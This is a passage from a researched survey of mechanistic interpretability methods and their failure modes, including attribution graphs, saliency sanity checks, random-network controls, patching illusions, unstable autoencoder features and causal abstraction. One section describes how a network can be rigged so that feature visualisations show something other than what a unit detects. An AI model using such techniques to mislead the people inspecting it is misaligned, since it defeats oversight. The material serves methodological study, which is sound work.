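The 6 + 9 feature also appears in text that doesn't ask for a sum. One example is a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Claude has to predict the year. The year before the journal began was 1959, so the right answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the final digits being added are 9 and 6. When the researchers swapped the feature for its 9 + 9 counterpart, the prediction changed to 1998. This makes it much less likely that the feature is a by-product of how they worded the arithmetic prompts.

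Some graphs showed steps that are not apparent from the text. Before Claude wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the team suppressed "rabbit", Claude ended the line with "habit". When they inserted a planned word of their choice in 25 poems, Claude ended the line with that word 70% of the time. But they found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack the features that would show it.

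### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in these cases they describe a small fraction of the mechanisms involved, and that their published examples are the successes.

The largest known gap in attribution graphs is their treatment of attention. Because the method fixes the attention weights, a graph can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended to the position it came from. In the circuit for Mary and John, the S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend. An attribution graph of that sentence would show "Mary" reaching the output but not how the model selected Mary over John. Lindsey and colleagues ran into this problem when Claude completed sentences about the opposite of "small", where an important link between "opposite" and "large" seemed to run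 through attention.

Cross-layer transcoders can also represent a chain of steps as a shorter one. For a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, transcoders trained on separate layers showed features for the city and the country reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer version showed only a few direct connections. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports the same fault in a toy model whose true circuit is known. The transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of single-step computations that gave the same results, and the usual sparsity penalty could encourage this.

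### Circuit tracing in 2026

Other groups now trace circuits in open models. According to Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen, one public library supports Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with up to 4 billion parameters, and the research group EleutherAI has released another. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to versions of Gemma 3 that accept images. Producing a graph for a simple question about a picture took 20 minutes on one high-end processor. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the method to models that generate images by removing noise in many steps. Each of its graphs explains a single feature at one position and one step, so the method is still far from explaining a whole image.

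Computing a graph is now much easier than reading it, and recent work has tried to automate the reading. *ADAG* (2026) builds its graphs from MLP neurons, which avoids training a transcoder. It then groups the neurons by how they influence one another and the output, and has a language model describe each group. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) give a language model a description of each feature and ask it to group the features. For 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the language model found a group for the intermediate step. By automated measures, its groups were as interpretable as those made by people. Patel and colleagues also had the language model annotate 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia text, and had another model pick out those that seemed worth a person's time.

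These results show that language models can save people a lot of sorting. They are weaker evidence that the groups are right, because a language model has already learned that Dallas is in Texas and might form a Texas group whatever the graph contains. Intervening on the groups in the original model would be a better test.

Published circuits are an especially poor test for AI systems that do interpretability research, because a system that remembers a circuit may appear to have found it even if it learned nothing from its experiments. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit for Mary and John from memory. The answer lists the name movers, the S-inhibition heads and the locations of particular heads, but it credits the discovery to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research.

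## How do convincing explanations turn out to be wrong?

GPT-5's recited account of the circuit for Mary and John was mostly right. A wrong explanation that looks just as good is harder to guard against. Researchers have often exposed such explanations by running a method on a network that has learned nothing, where any explanation based on learned mechanisms must be false. They have found mistakes at every step, from looking at a picture to interpreting an intervention.

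### Saliency maps of a scrambled network

A saliency map marks the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to the output. The simplest kind shows how quickly a score, such as the one for "bird", would change if each pixel changed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of an image classifier, Inception v3, with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input. By the end, the network could no longer recognise anything, so a map that explained how it recognised a bird should have changed completely.

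The simple gradient maps did change, and so did those of GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. But the maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through each ReLU, stayed almost the same. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training. The team also trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the examples. These networks could only guess on new images, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the answer.

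Other methods were misleading mainly when people judged the results by eye. One multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. If a digit is on a black background, every background pixel is 0, so the product is 0 whatever the gradient is, and the digit's shape shows up even when the gradients are random. With this method, a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been given random weights, although the pattern of positive and negative values had stopped resembling the original almost immediately.

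These results rule out Guided Backpropagation's maps as evidence of what those networks had learned. They don't show that gradient maps are correct, because a map can change with the weights and still mislead. Whether a method passes can also depend on the data. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) reports that Guided Backpropagation passed a similar test on chest X-rays. A method passed that test if randomising the weights changed its maps at least as much as switching to a different image typically would. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) cites later work by Yona and Greenfeld that also found that the test's results depend on the data, so a method needs to be checked again on each kind of data.

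### Images made to excite a unit

Feature visualisation starts with random noise and adjusts the image step by step until it strongly activates a chosen unit. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can make these images show almost anything. Suppose F is the activation of a unit that detects feathers and D is that of a unit that detects donuts. They added a classifier E, which is 1 for natural photographs and 0 for generated images, and connected the three like this:

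B = ReLU(D − kE)
C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))
A = B + C, where k is a large constant.

The classifier, E, outputs 1 on a photograph, so B is zero and A equals F. On a generated image, E outputs 0, so C is zero and A equals D. A therefore detects feathers in ordinary use, but its visualisation shows a donut. The classifier was right 99.49% of the time. When the team changed the visualisations of the whole last layer of InceptionV1 in this way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make units display the *Mona Lisa*.

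Few networks have been sabotaged, so it matters more whether visualisations are reliable in ordinary ones. Geirhos and colleagues generated an image to visualise the "cat" unit in an unmodified InceptionV1, then compared the activations it produced in earlier layers with those produced by photographs of cats. They did the same for other categories. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the activations for a generated image differed from those for photographs of its own category about as much as the activations for photographs of unrelated categories did. They became more similar only in the last third. The generated images and the photographs seem to activate the same unit largely through different paths in the network.

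There is also a mathematical limit on how well we can predict a unit's activations from the images that activate it most and least. If we know those two activations and guess their midpoint for every other image, we are never wrong by more than half the range between them. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, without strong assumptions about the unit, no other rule can guarantee a smaller error, because very different functions can share the same extremes.

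A visualisation still shows something that strongly activates the unit, so it is a good source of hypotheses. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations for exploration, not confirmation. Their advice matters for the neuron that seemed to detect cats and cars, because part of the evidence against a shared property such as sleekness came from generated images. The limits of visualisation may also help explain how researchers could have misread the car circuit in the same network, as Cammarata now thinks they did.

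### A different concept in every dataset

Real examples avoid the problem of artificial images but can also mislead. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. The top sentences for neuron 221 followed a different pattern in each dataset, and any one of these patterns would have supported a confident label. In data from the website Quora, they were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with dates. In novels, they described someone pulling an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

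To find out how common this was, the team had pairs of annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. The annotators did not know whether they were reading top examples or a random selection.

| Where the ten sentences came from | Both annotators found a pattern |
| --- | --- |
| Top examples for a neuron | 80% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 82% |
| A random selection | 14% |

Across the four datasets in the study, annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron. The main reason seems to be that BERT puts similar sentences close together and gives each dataset its own region of activation space. The sentences furthest along any direction within a region are often neighbours, so they have something in common whether or not the direction means anything.

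A pattern in the top examples from one dataset is therefore weak evidence for a neuron's role. But the comparison with random directions is less damaging than it looks, because the "neurons" tested were the individual numbers in BERT's final representation of a sentence, which resemble coordinates of the residual stream. Features have more reason to line up with MLP neurons, so random directions might do worse against those.

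Some meanings did carry over between datasets. For 5.9% of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more common, or steadily less common, as the neuron's activation rose in both the novels and a set of Wikipedia passages. The expected share would be about 3% if the two datasets were unrelated. Researchers can look for these more general meanings by writing a neuron's description from one dataset and testing it on another.

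### Interpretable features from random weights

Automated scores were supposed to replace this kind of subjective reading. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested these scores on open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the original models and on copies with random weights. A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder and used each description to judge whether the marked tokens in a passage were ones where the feature was active.

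In the largest of these models, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. They were further apart in the smallest models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that such scores differed between a trained one-layer model and a random one. Heap and colleagues also included a control in which they replaced each token's starting activation with fresh noise every time the token appeared. Scores in this control were close to chance, so the scoring procedure doesn't give everything a high score.

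A random network can produce readable features because it preserves some of the structure in its input. If an activation x is a sum of a few feature directions, multiplying it by any matrix W gives

Wx = f₁(Wd₁) + f₂(Wd₂) + …

The directions have changed, but the same few features are active, and researchers can still use an autoencoder to look for them. Random ReLU layers also seem to preserve this structure, or even increase it, though Heap and colleagues have not settled which effect matters more.

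One feature from an untrained model was active on the word "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. The description "the word 'trainers'" would be accurate and deserve a high score, but it would describe the text rather than anything the model had learned.

To measure this difference, the team calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens:

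H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …),

where each p is one token's share of the feature's total activity. With logarithms to base 2, a feature active on a single token has H = 0, and one spread equally over eight tokens has H = 3. In trained models, this number rose in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. In random models, it was usually lower and did not rise in the same way. Only the trained models had many features that were both spread over different tokens and easy to describe.

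So a high average score does not show that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues' result doesn't show that the features of trained models are unreal, and they reject that conclusion. Their result also doesn't weaken the evidence from interventions, such as the effect of the "error in code" feature on Claude's predictions.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses a different control. It keeps the trained language model and restricts the autoencoder instead, for example by fixing its feature directions at random values. On Gemma 2 2B, the restricted autoencoders came close to ordinary ones:

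| Measure | Ordinary | Restricted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts by changing features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This comparison is a broader challenge because it includes a test that intervenes on the model. But one of its restrictions still leaves a lot of room for learning. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, so a direction of length 1 can have a learned part, perpendicular to that starting point, of length up to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. That is large in a space with 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The comparison shows that restricted directions score almost as well as free ones on these benchmarks, but it does not show that random directions are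 as good as learned ones.

### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that failures like these need a general remedy. The name comes from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal appeared to track the task, because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If 1,000 places contain only noise and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 50 will look significant.

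The paper reproduces the problem with a version of BERT whose weights are all random. Several patterns in its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the weak correlations, but the probe would still beat chance. This is because a random network still passes on information about which words it received, and words like "awful" are strong evidence that a review is negative.

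The proposed solution is to compare a trained network with many random ones. If B random networks give B scores, then

p = (1 + number of random scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

A small p means that random networks would rarely do as well. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01.

Comparing trained models with random networks changed the results of some well-known kinds of probing experiment. For film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. A third experiment used Pythia to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The model's token embeddings, the activations it starts with, already explained about 45% of the variation. Random layers reduced this to about 38%.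 Trained layers improved it slightly, and by the final layers the difference from random was clear.

A layer that fails this test may still contain the information, but the probe's success is not evidence that the layers computed it. What the test measures depends on which parts of the network are randomised. The place-name experiment kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the later layers, so it measured what those layers add. Randomising everything would have measured what the embeddings and later layers add together.

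One objection is that better methods will fix these problems without a new statistical framework. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that many of the fixes so far have been statistical, introduced case by case. That is fair, but comparison with a random network can only catch explanations that also fit random networks. An explanation can pass this test and still be one of several that fit the trained network equally well, which the paper considers the deeper problem.

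### A patch that opens an unused path

Interventions are supposed to show what a network really uses. Ablation can make an important component look unimportant when other components compensate. Patching can produce the opposite error, according to Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. They studied subspace patching, which copies only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction v:

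patched activation = original + (p′ − p)v,

where p and p′ are the positions of the original and the source activation along v.

Consider a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x
output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃.

The signal travels through h₃. The unit h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and h₂ could affect the output but is always zero. If x = 1 and we patch in an activation from x = 5 along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching h₃ would give the same output, but this patch leaves h₃ unchanged. Instead, the change in h₁ makes h₂ nonzero, which never happens in normal use.

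Makelov and colleagues found what looks like the same thing in GPT-2 Small, on the task with Mary and John. They used training to find two directions that represent which name comes first, one in an MLP layer that seemed to contribute little to the task and one in the residual stream. They then copied the model's activation along each direction between sentences with the names in opposite orders, and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 100% removes the average preference, and a larger one reverses it.

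| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, minus the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, minus the part that cannot affect the layer's output | 127.5% | 63.1% |

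Removing the part of the direction that has no effect of its own, like h₁ in the toy network, eliminated most of the effect in the MLP layer, but most of the effect remained in the residual stream.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this test can also reject correct explanations. In the toy network, everyone agrees that h₃ carries the signal. But the part of its direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that part alone changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. By this standard, h₃ would be an illusion too. Wu and colleagues prefer to describe such effects as facts about how networks represent information. They also count changing 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, regardless of what happened to the logit difference.

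Wu and colleagues are right about the toy network, and Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that its division into real and unused paths is somewhat artificial. The better evidence in GPT-2 comes from patching the whole MLP layer, which gives it values that really occur together. This slightly strengthened the right answer. Patching the learned direction had a large effect only because the rest of the layer stayed unchanged. The layer may still contain two real signals that normally cancel, but Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely to be true of so many layers.

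*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) makes the same comparison using these figures and points out that even the accepted direction in the residual stream had a larger effect than patching the whole stream (140.7% compared with 123.6%). Training a direction to change the answer can therefore exaggerate the effect of a real signal as well as create a false one.

A direction like the one in the MLP layer can still be useful for controlling a model, but that isn't evidence that the model normally uses it. Makelov and colleagues suggest that this explains why changing a layer's weights can edit a fact in a language model even if the layer doesn't seem to store that fact.

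### When the score or the data decides

The dispute about GPT-2 was partly about which score to trust. The logit difference can fall by half without changing the answer. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a model's probability for the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. But Makelov and colleagues argue that counting changed answers misses components that contribute to the same task, since three components that each shift the model's preference by half could together reverse it.

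Scores for circuits have the same problem, and the choice of ablation adds to it. Take the two-neuron network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1, and propose a circuit containing only h₁. With h₂ set to zero, the circuit gets three of the four answers exactly right and has a mean squared error of 1. With h₂ set to its average, it gets none exactly right, but its mean squared error is only 0.75. Researchers can make either method of ablation look better by choosing the score. A circuit's score means little unless we know how they removed everything else.

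The range of inputs matters just as much. A simplified network without h₂ matches the original perfectly on a dataset that never includes the input (1,1), but gives 2 instead of 0 on that input. The transcoders that imitated a small language model failed in a similar way on unfamiliar activations. A good match on familiar inputs shows that a simplified model summarises the original's behaviour on those inputs well, but not that it works in the same way. Testing it on unfamiliar inputs is often the best way to find out whether it does.

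Wu and colleagues make a related criticism of a second experiment by Makelov and colleagues, on factual recall. For each pair of facts, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction to turn one answer into the other, then evaluated it on the same pair. Many directions could probably do this without representing anything general. A direction for "the city where a landmark is" should also work for landmarks that weren't used to find it.

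### Which safeguards researchers use

Researchers could have caught each of these failures with a control. Running a method on a network with random weights shows whether its scores depend on learning. Comparing an explanation with a rival, as with the Clock and the Pizza, shows whether a good fit is enough to support it. Researchers can test a label by using it to predict data that they didn't use to choose it, and they can patch a whole layer to help check a direction found inside it.

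Researchers use these controls unevenly. Bricken and colleagues included a model with shuffled weights in 2023, and inneratom-ai compared a model's own sorting of tokens with an ordinary clustering method. Held-out tests are fairly common in the newer circuit studies. Arora and colleagues chose their neurons on one set of sentences and tested them on another, and Ameisen and colleagues finalized their labels before intervening. But Goodfire's judge only had to distinguish a neuron's passages from random text, so the test did not compare the description with a close rival.

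The computation required is a reasonable excuse for skipping random-network controls only with some methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that 20 random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05, and that some controls need only a single pass through the model. This is true for probes, but a sparse autoencoder has to be trained again for every random network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, training each autoencoder took about 12 hours on one processor. Twenty such controls would be practical for Gemma 2 2B but probably not for a leading model.

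Papers often leave out statements of uncertainty even where they would take little work to produce. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* repeated most of its main comparisons with three random starts, but ran the interpretability test only once. Heap and colleagues used five random starts for their smallest model. Papers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that give the predicted answer, as a single number. If 85 out of 100 swaps succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 77% to 91%. That interval accounts only for chance in which swaps the researchers tried.

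## Is there one correct decomposition, and do the methods find it when it is known?

For most networks, researchers have no known correct explanation to check theirs against, even if they use every control. They have therefore built networks whose workings they know in advance, to test whether their methods recover those workings. They have also listed every explanation of some very small networks, to see whether there is only one.

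### Networks with a known answer

Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind researchers released in 2023, turns a short program, such as one that sorts a list, into the weights of a transformer. The compiler assigns each step to an attention head or MLP layer, so researchers can compare the circuit that a method finds with the true one. But unlike typical trained networks, a compiled network normally gives each variable its own direction and does nothing but run its program, so a method can succeed on it without dealing with superposition.

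InterpBench (2024) is a set of transformers trained by gradient descent, as ordinary models are. They are also trained to pass interchange interventions, the swap tests described earlier, on a chosen circuit and to rely on nothing outside it. Their weights look more natural than Tracr's, but the networks still differ from ordinary ones, which may have backup parts or several ways of doing a task. Methods based on swaps probably also have an advantage on networks trained with them.

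The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, mostly uses ordinary language models, whose true circuits are unknown. It therefore scores a proposed circuit by how well the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, and several different circuits could do that equally well. The best methods for finding circuits either estimated each connection's effect from gradients or learned which connections to keep. The best method for locating a variable of a given algorithm trained directions until swapping activations along them produced the right answers. On that task, sparse autoencoder features did no better than neurons.

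### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations pass such tests. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. Like the two-neuron network described earlier, it outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1.

They first tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and found 85 that still gave all the right answers. For each circuit, they then listed the ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as "and" or "or", that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of about 536 readings per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in total.

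They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and using swaps to look for neurons that hold its intermediate values. They tried two algorithms and found 159 ways of matching them to the network, with at least one for each algorithm, for which every swap gave the predicted answer.

Some of the 45,543 readings would probably fail a stricter test. A logic gate has only two values, so someone has to decide which activations count as "on". That choice can make h₁ in the two-neuron network look like an "or" gate until causal scrubbing shows that it isn't one. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they passed a test that intervenes on the network.

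The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. These are underestimates because the search skipped circuits that kept most of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit explanation.

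Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, though the improvement stopped at about four functions. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which have to fit many tasks into their weights. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone. Any claim that the problem disappears in large models would need support.

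### Features that change with the random seed

Researchers can run the same method twice on a language model and compare the results, even though nobody can list every explanation of the model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They then matched each autoencoder's features with the other's to make the matches as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. This standard is fairly generous because it allows directions to differ by up to about 45 degrees.

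Two autoencoders for a layer of Pythia 160M, each with about 33,000 features, shared 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, the share was 30%. Among nine autoencoders for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

Some of the features that failed to recur were still meaningful. One responded to definite articles and other common words in legal text, and its description scored 0.91 out of 1 in an automated test. Features that recurred in more runs had better descriptions on average, but a good description did not guarantee that another run would find the same feature.

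Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this more precisely with 96 autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one autoencoder, they calculated the share of the other 95 that contained a similar feature. They called a feature stable if this share was at least 95%, and unstable if it was at most 5%. The type of autoencoder made a large difference:

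| Type | Active features per token | Variation explained | Stable | Unstable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the matching rule was looser, comparing only decoder directions and letting several features share a partner. More training helped TopK only up to a point, and about 8% of its features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

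Unstable features affect the model's predictions less than stable ones do. They are active less often, and many respond to fragments of words or to punctuation. Even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to allow for their lower activity, the predictions suffered much less. Stability also distinguishes a trained model from a random one, which automated descriptions failed to do. When the team trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, but many of the remaining features still had high-scoring descriptions.

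### Stable regions and unstable features

Unstable features may be different ways of dividing the same region of activation space. For example, any point in a plane can be described by its distance north and east, or by its distance north-east and north-west. Two autoencoders could learn different directions and still cover the same plane.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial activations with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 features general directions and placed the other 20 in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. The autoencoders found the 80 general features almost every time. A feature learned from the plane matched the true features poorly and reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs. However, the runs agreed on the plane itself more than chance would explain.

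This experiment has a known correct decomposition, so disagreement between runs does not prove that no correct decomposition exists. A further analysis of activations with only one unstable feature partly recovered the 20 features, so the data still contained some information that the autoencoder had failed to extract.

In GPT-2, the main directions of one run's unstable features accounted for another run's unstable features nearly as well as for its own. This supports the idea of a shared region, but the region is much bigger than a plane. By the researchers' measure, unstable features spread over roughly 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for stable ones. Assigning a role to a region that large would be difficult. The researchers also say they have not shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

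### Is Einstein one feature or six?

Even if every run found the same features, they might not be the basic parts of the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit can be divided further).

One test of completeness moves features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Adding a feature that duplicates information the smaller autoencoder already has makes the reconstruction worse, because that information is then counted twice. An improvement therefore means that the smaller autoencoder was missing something. In an autoencoder with 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in a smaller one with 768 features, including a feature for the phrase "make sure". Adding such features improved the reconstruction on average, so the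 smaller autoencoder was incomplete.

To test whether features can be broken down further, the team trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It described each of the 49,152 features as a combination of about four parts from a list of 2,304. The feature for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

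The test of completeness is more convincing than the test of atomicity. The combinations accounted for only 55% of the variation in the feature directions, so the remainder could include something specific to Einstein. Even if "Einstein" can be written as a sum of broader concepts, the model may still use it as one unit. To find out, researchers would have to change the broader concepts separately and see whether later layers respond to them separately.

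Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying autoencoders of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

### How any network can match any algorithm

Swap tests are supposed to provide firmer evidence than a list of features, but they depend on a translation between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. The researcher applies a reversible function φ to a layer's activations h, replaces one of the resulting numbers with its value from another run, and translates back:

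h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with one number replaced).

The network then continues from h′. Usually φ is a rotation, which makes each variable a direction in activation space. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that if φ can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all texts can.
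- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible answer.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a number to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers.

The proof constructs φ one layer at a time:

1. Since every input produces different activations, φ can give each of them its own code and store a version of that code in every one of its output numbers. Any variable of any algorithm can then be worked out from any one of these numbers.
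2. A swap combines numbers from different runs. Such a combination never occurs in normal use, so φ⁻¹ is still free to turn it into any unused activation.
3. For each combination, work out what the algorithm would answer, and choose an unused activation that makes the network give that answer. There are always enough of these, because the combinations can be put in a numbered list and the suitable activations are too numerous for any such list.

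In the earlier example, a network adds x, y and z, and the false claim is that it starts by computing y + z. This claim predicts an output of 15 after the swap. An unrestricted translation φ can map the swapped combination to activations that make the network output 15, and it can produce the predicted output for every other swap in the same way. φ is then a lookup table of the algorithm's answers, so a perfect score is no evidence for the claim.

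The third step fails if φ is linear, such as a rotation. In a layer with 1,000 neurons, what a linear φ does to 1,000 linearly independent activations determines what it does to all the others, so it can't send every combination wherever the algorithm requires.

The theorem also fails if a layer loses information about the input. The two-neuron network has the same activations, h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, for the inputs (0,1) and (1,0). If its hidden layer stored the value of a separately, then with (0,1) as the base, swapping in a from (1,0) should change the answer to 0, while swapping it in from (0,1) should leave the answer at 1. But both sources have identical activations, so no translation can produce two different answers. This exception probably doesn't apply to large language models, because the paper proves that transformers with random weights almost surely keep all the information about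 their input, if we ignore rounding.

### Perfect scores without the ability

The theorem shows that a suitable φ exists, but not that training would find one. To test whether it would, the researchers used a reversible neural network as φ and tried Pythia models on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm first determines the order of the names, then chooses the right name.

With a sufficiently complex φ, swaps gave the predicted answer every time in models with random weights. The method also matched the algorithm, though less accurately, to trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task. In these cases, φ must have supplied at least part of the ability that the algorithm was supposed to explain.

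Linear translations were much more informative. In the model with 410 million parameters, their score rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. But their score was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear translation can learn some of the task by itself.

The complex translations scored low on test sentences with names that had not appeared in φ's training. They still scored high on new sentences with familiar names, so the usual practice of holding back a random part of the data would not have revealed the problem.

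### What it costs to allow only linear translations

Researchers can avoid the theorem by allowing only linear translations, but then they have to assume that networks represent variables linearly. This isn't always true. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, but reports that nobody had yet found a variable stored this way in a pretrained large language model. The restriction therefore seems reasonable for language models, although researchers who search only for linear variables are unlikely to find any others.

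Restricting the swap test to linear maps makes it meaningful again but still leaves many rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues matched variables directly to groups of neurons, which is stricter than allowing any rotation, and still found 159 perfect matches.

### Preferring the shortest description

Another way to choose between explanations is to prefer the shortest one that is accurate enough. This would rule out the enormous table in the theorem, provided that the translation counts as part of the explanation. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, turn the idea into a measure in bits:

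total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections it needs.

The length of the explanation measures its complexity. The length of the corrections measures its faithfulness, since an explanation that leaves out more of what the model does needs more corrections. Because researchers have the whole network available, they can fix how much error they will accept and then look for the simplest explanation within that limit. It isn't enough for the explanation to reproduce the final output. For every component f, someone should be able to use the explanation to reconstruct a function f* that is close to the original:

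distance between f and f* ≤ ε, where ε is the permitted error.

Nobody can directly measure how complex an explanation is for a person, so Gauderis and colleagues use an upper limit with two parts:

complexity ≤ bits to describe the components and their connections + bits to describe how to interpret the components.

They calculate the bits needed for the components and connections in a small example classifier that turns 64 input numbers into scores for two animals and two colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each component or connection in the diagram.

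| Decomposition | Diagram | Weights | Total bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One large matrix | 3 × 16 = 48 | 256 × 8 = 2,048 | 2,096 |
| Three components, with animals and colours entangled | 10 × 16 = 160 | 208 × 8 = 1,664 | 1,824 |
| Three components, with animals and colours separate | 9 × 16 = 144 | 200 × 8 = 1,600 | 1,744 |

The separate version is 80 bits shorter than the entangled one, so by their criterion it is the better explanation unless its components take more than 80 extra bits to interpret. They should be no harder to interpret, because the colour component no longer depends on information about animals.

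The result can depend on how many bits are assigned to each component or connection. If each took 80 bits instead of 16, the single matrix would have the shorter description, with 2,288 bits compared with 2,320 for the separate version. The researchers call their way of assigning bits naive, and 80 may be unreasonably high, but someone has to set these values before using the method to choose an explanation.

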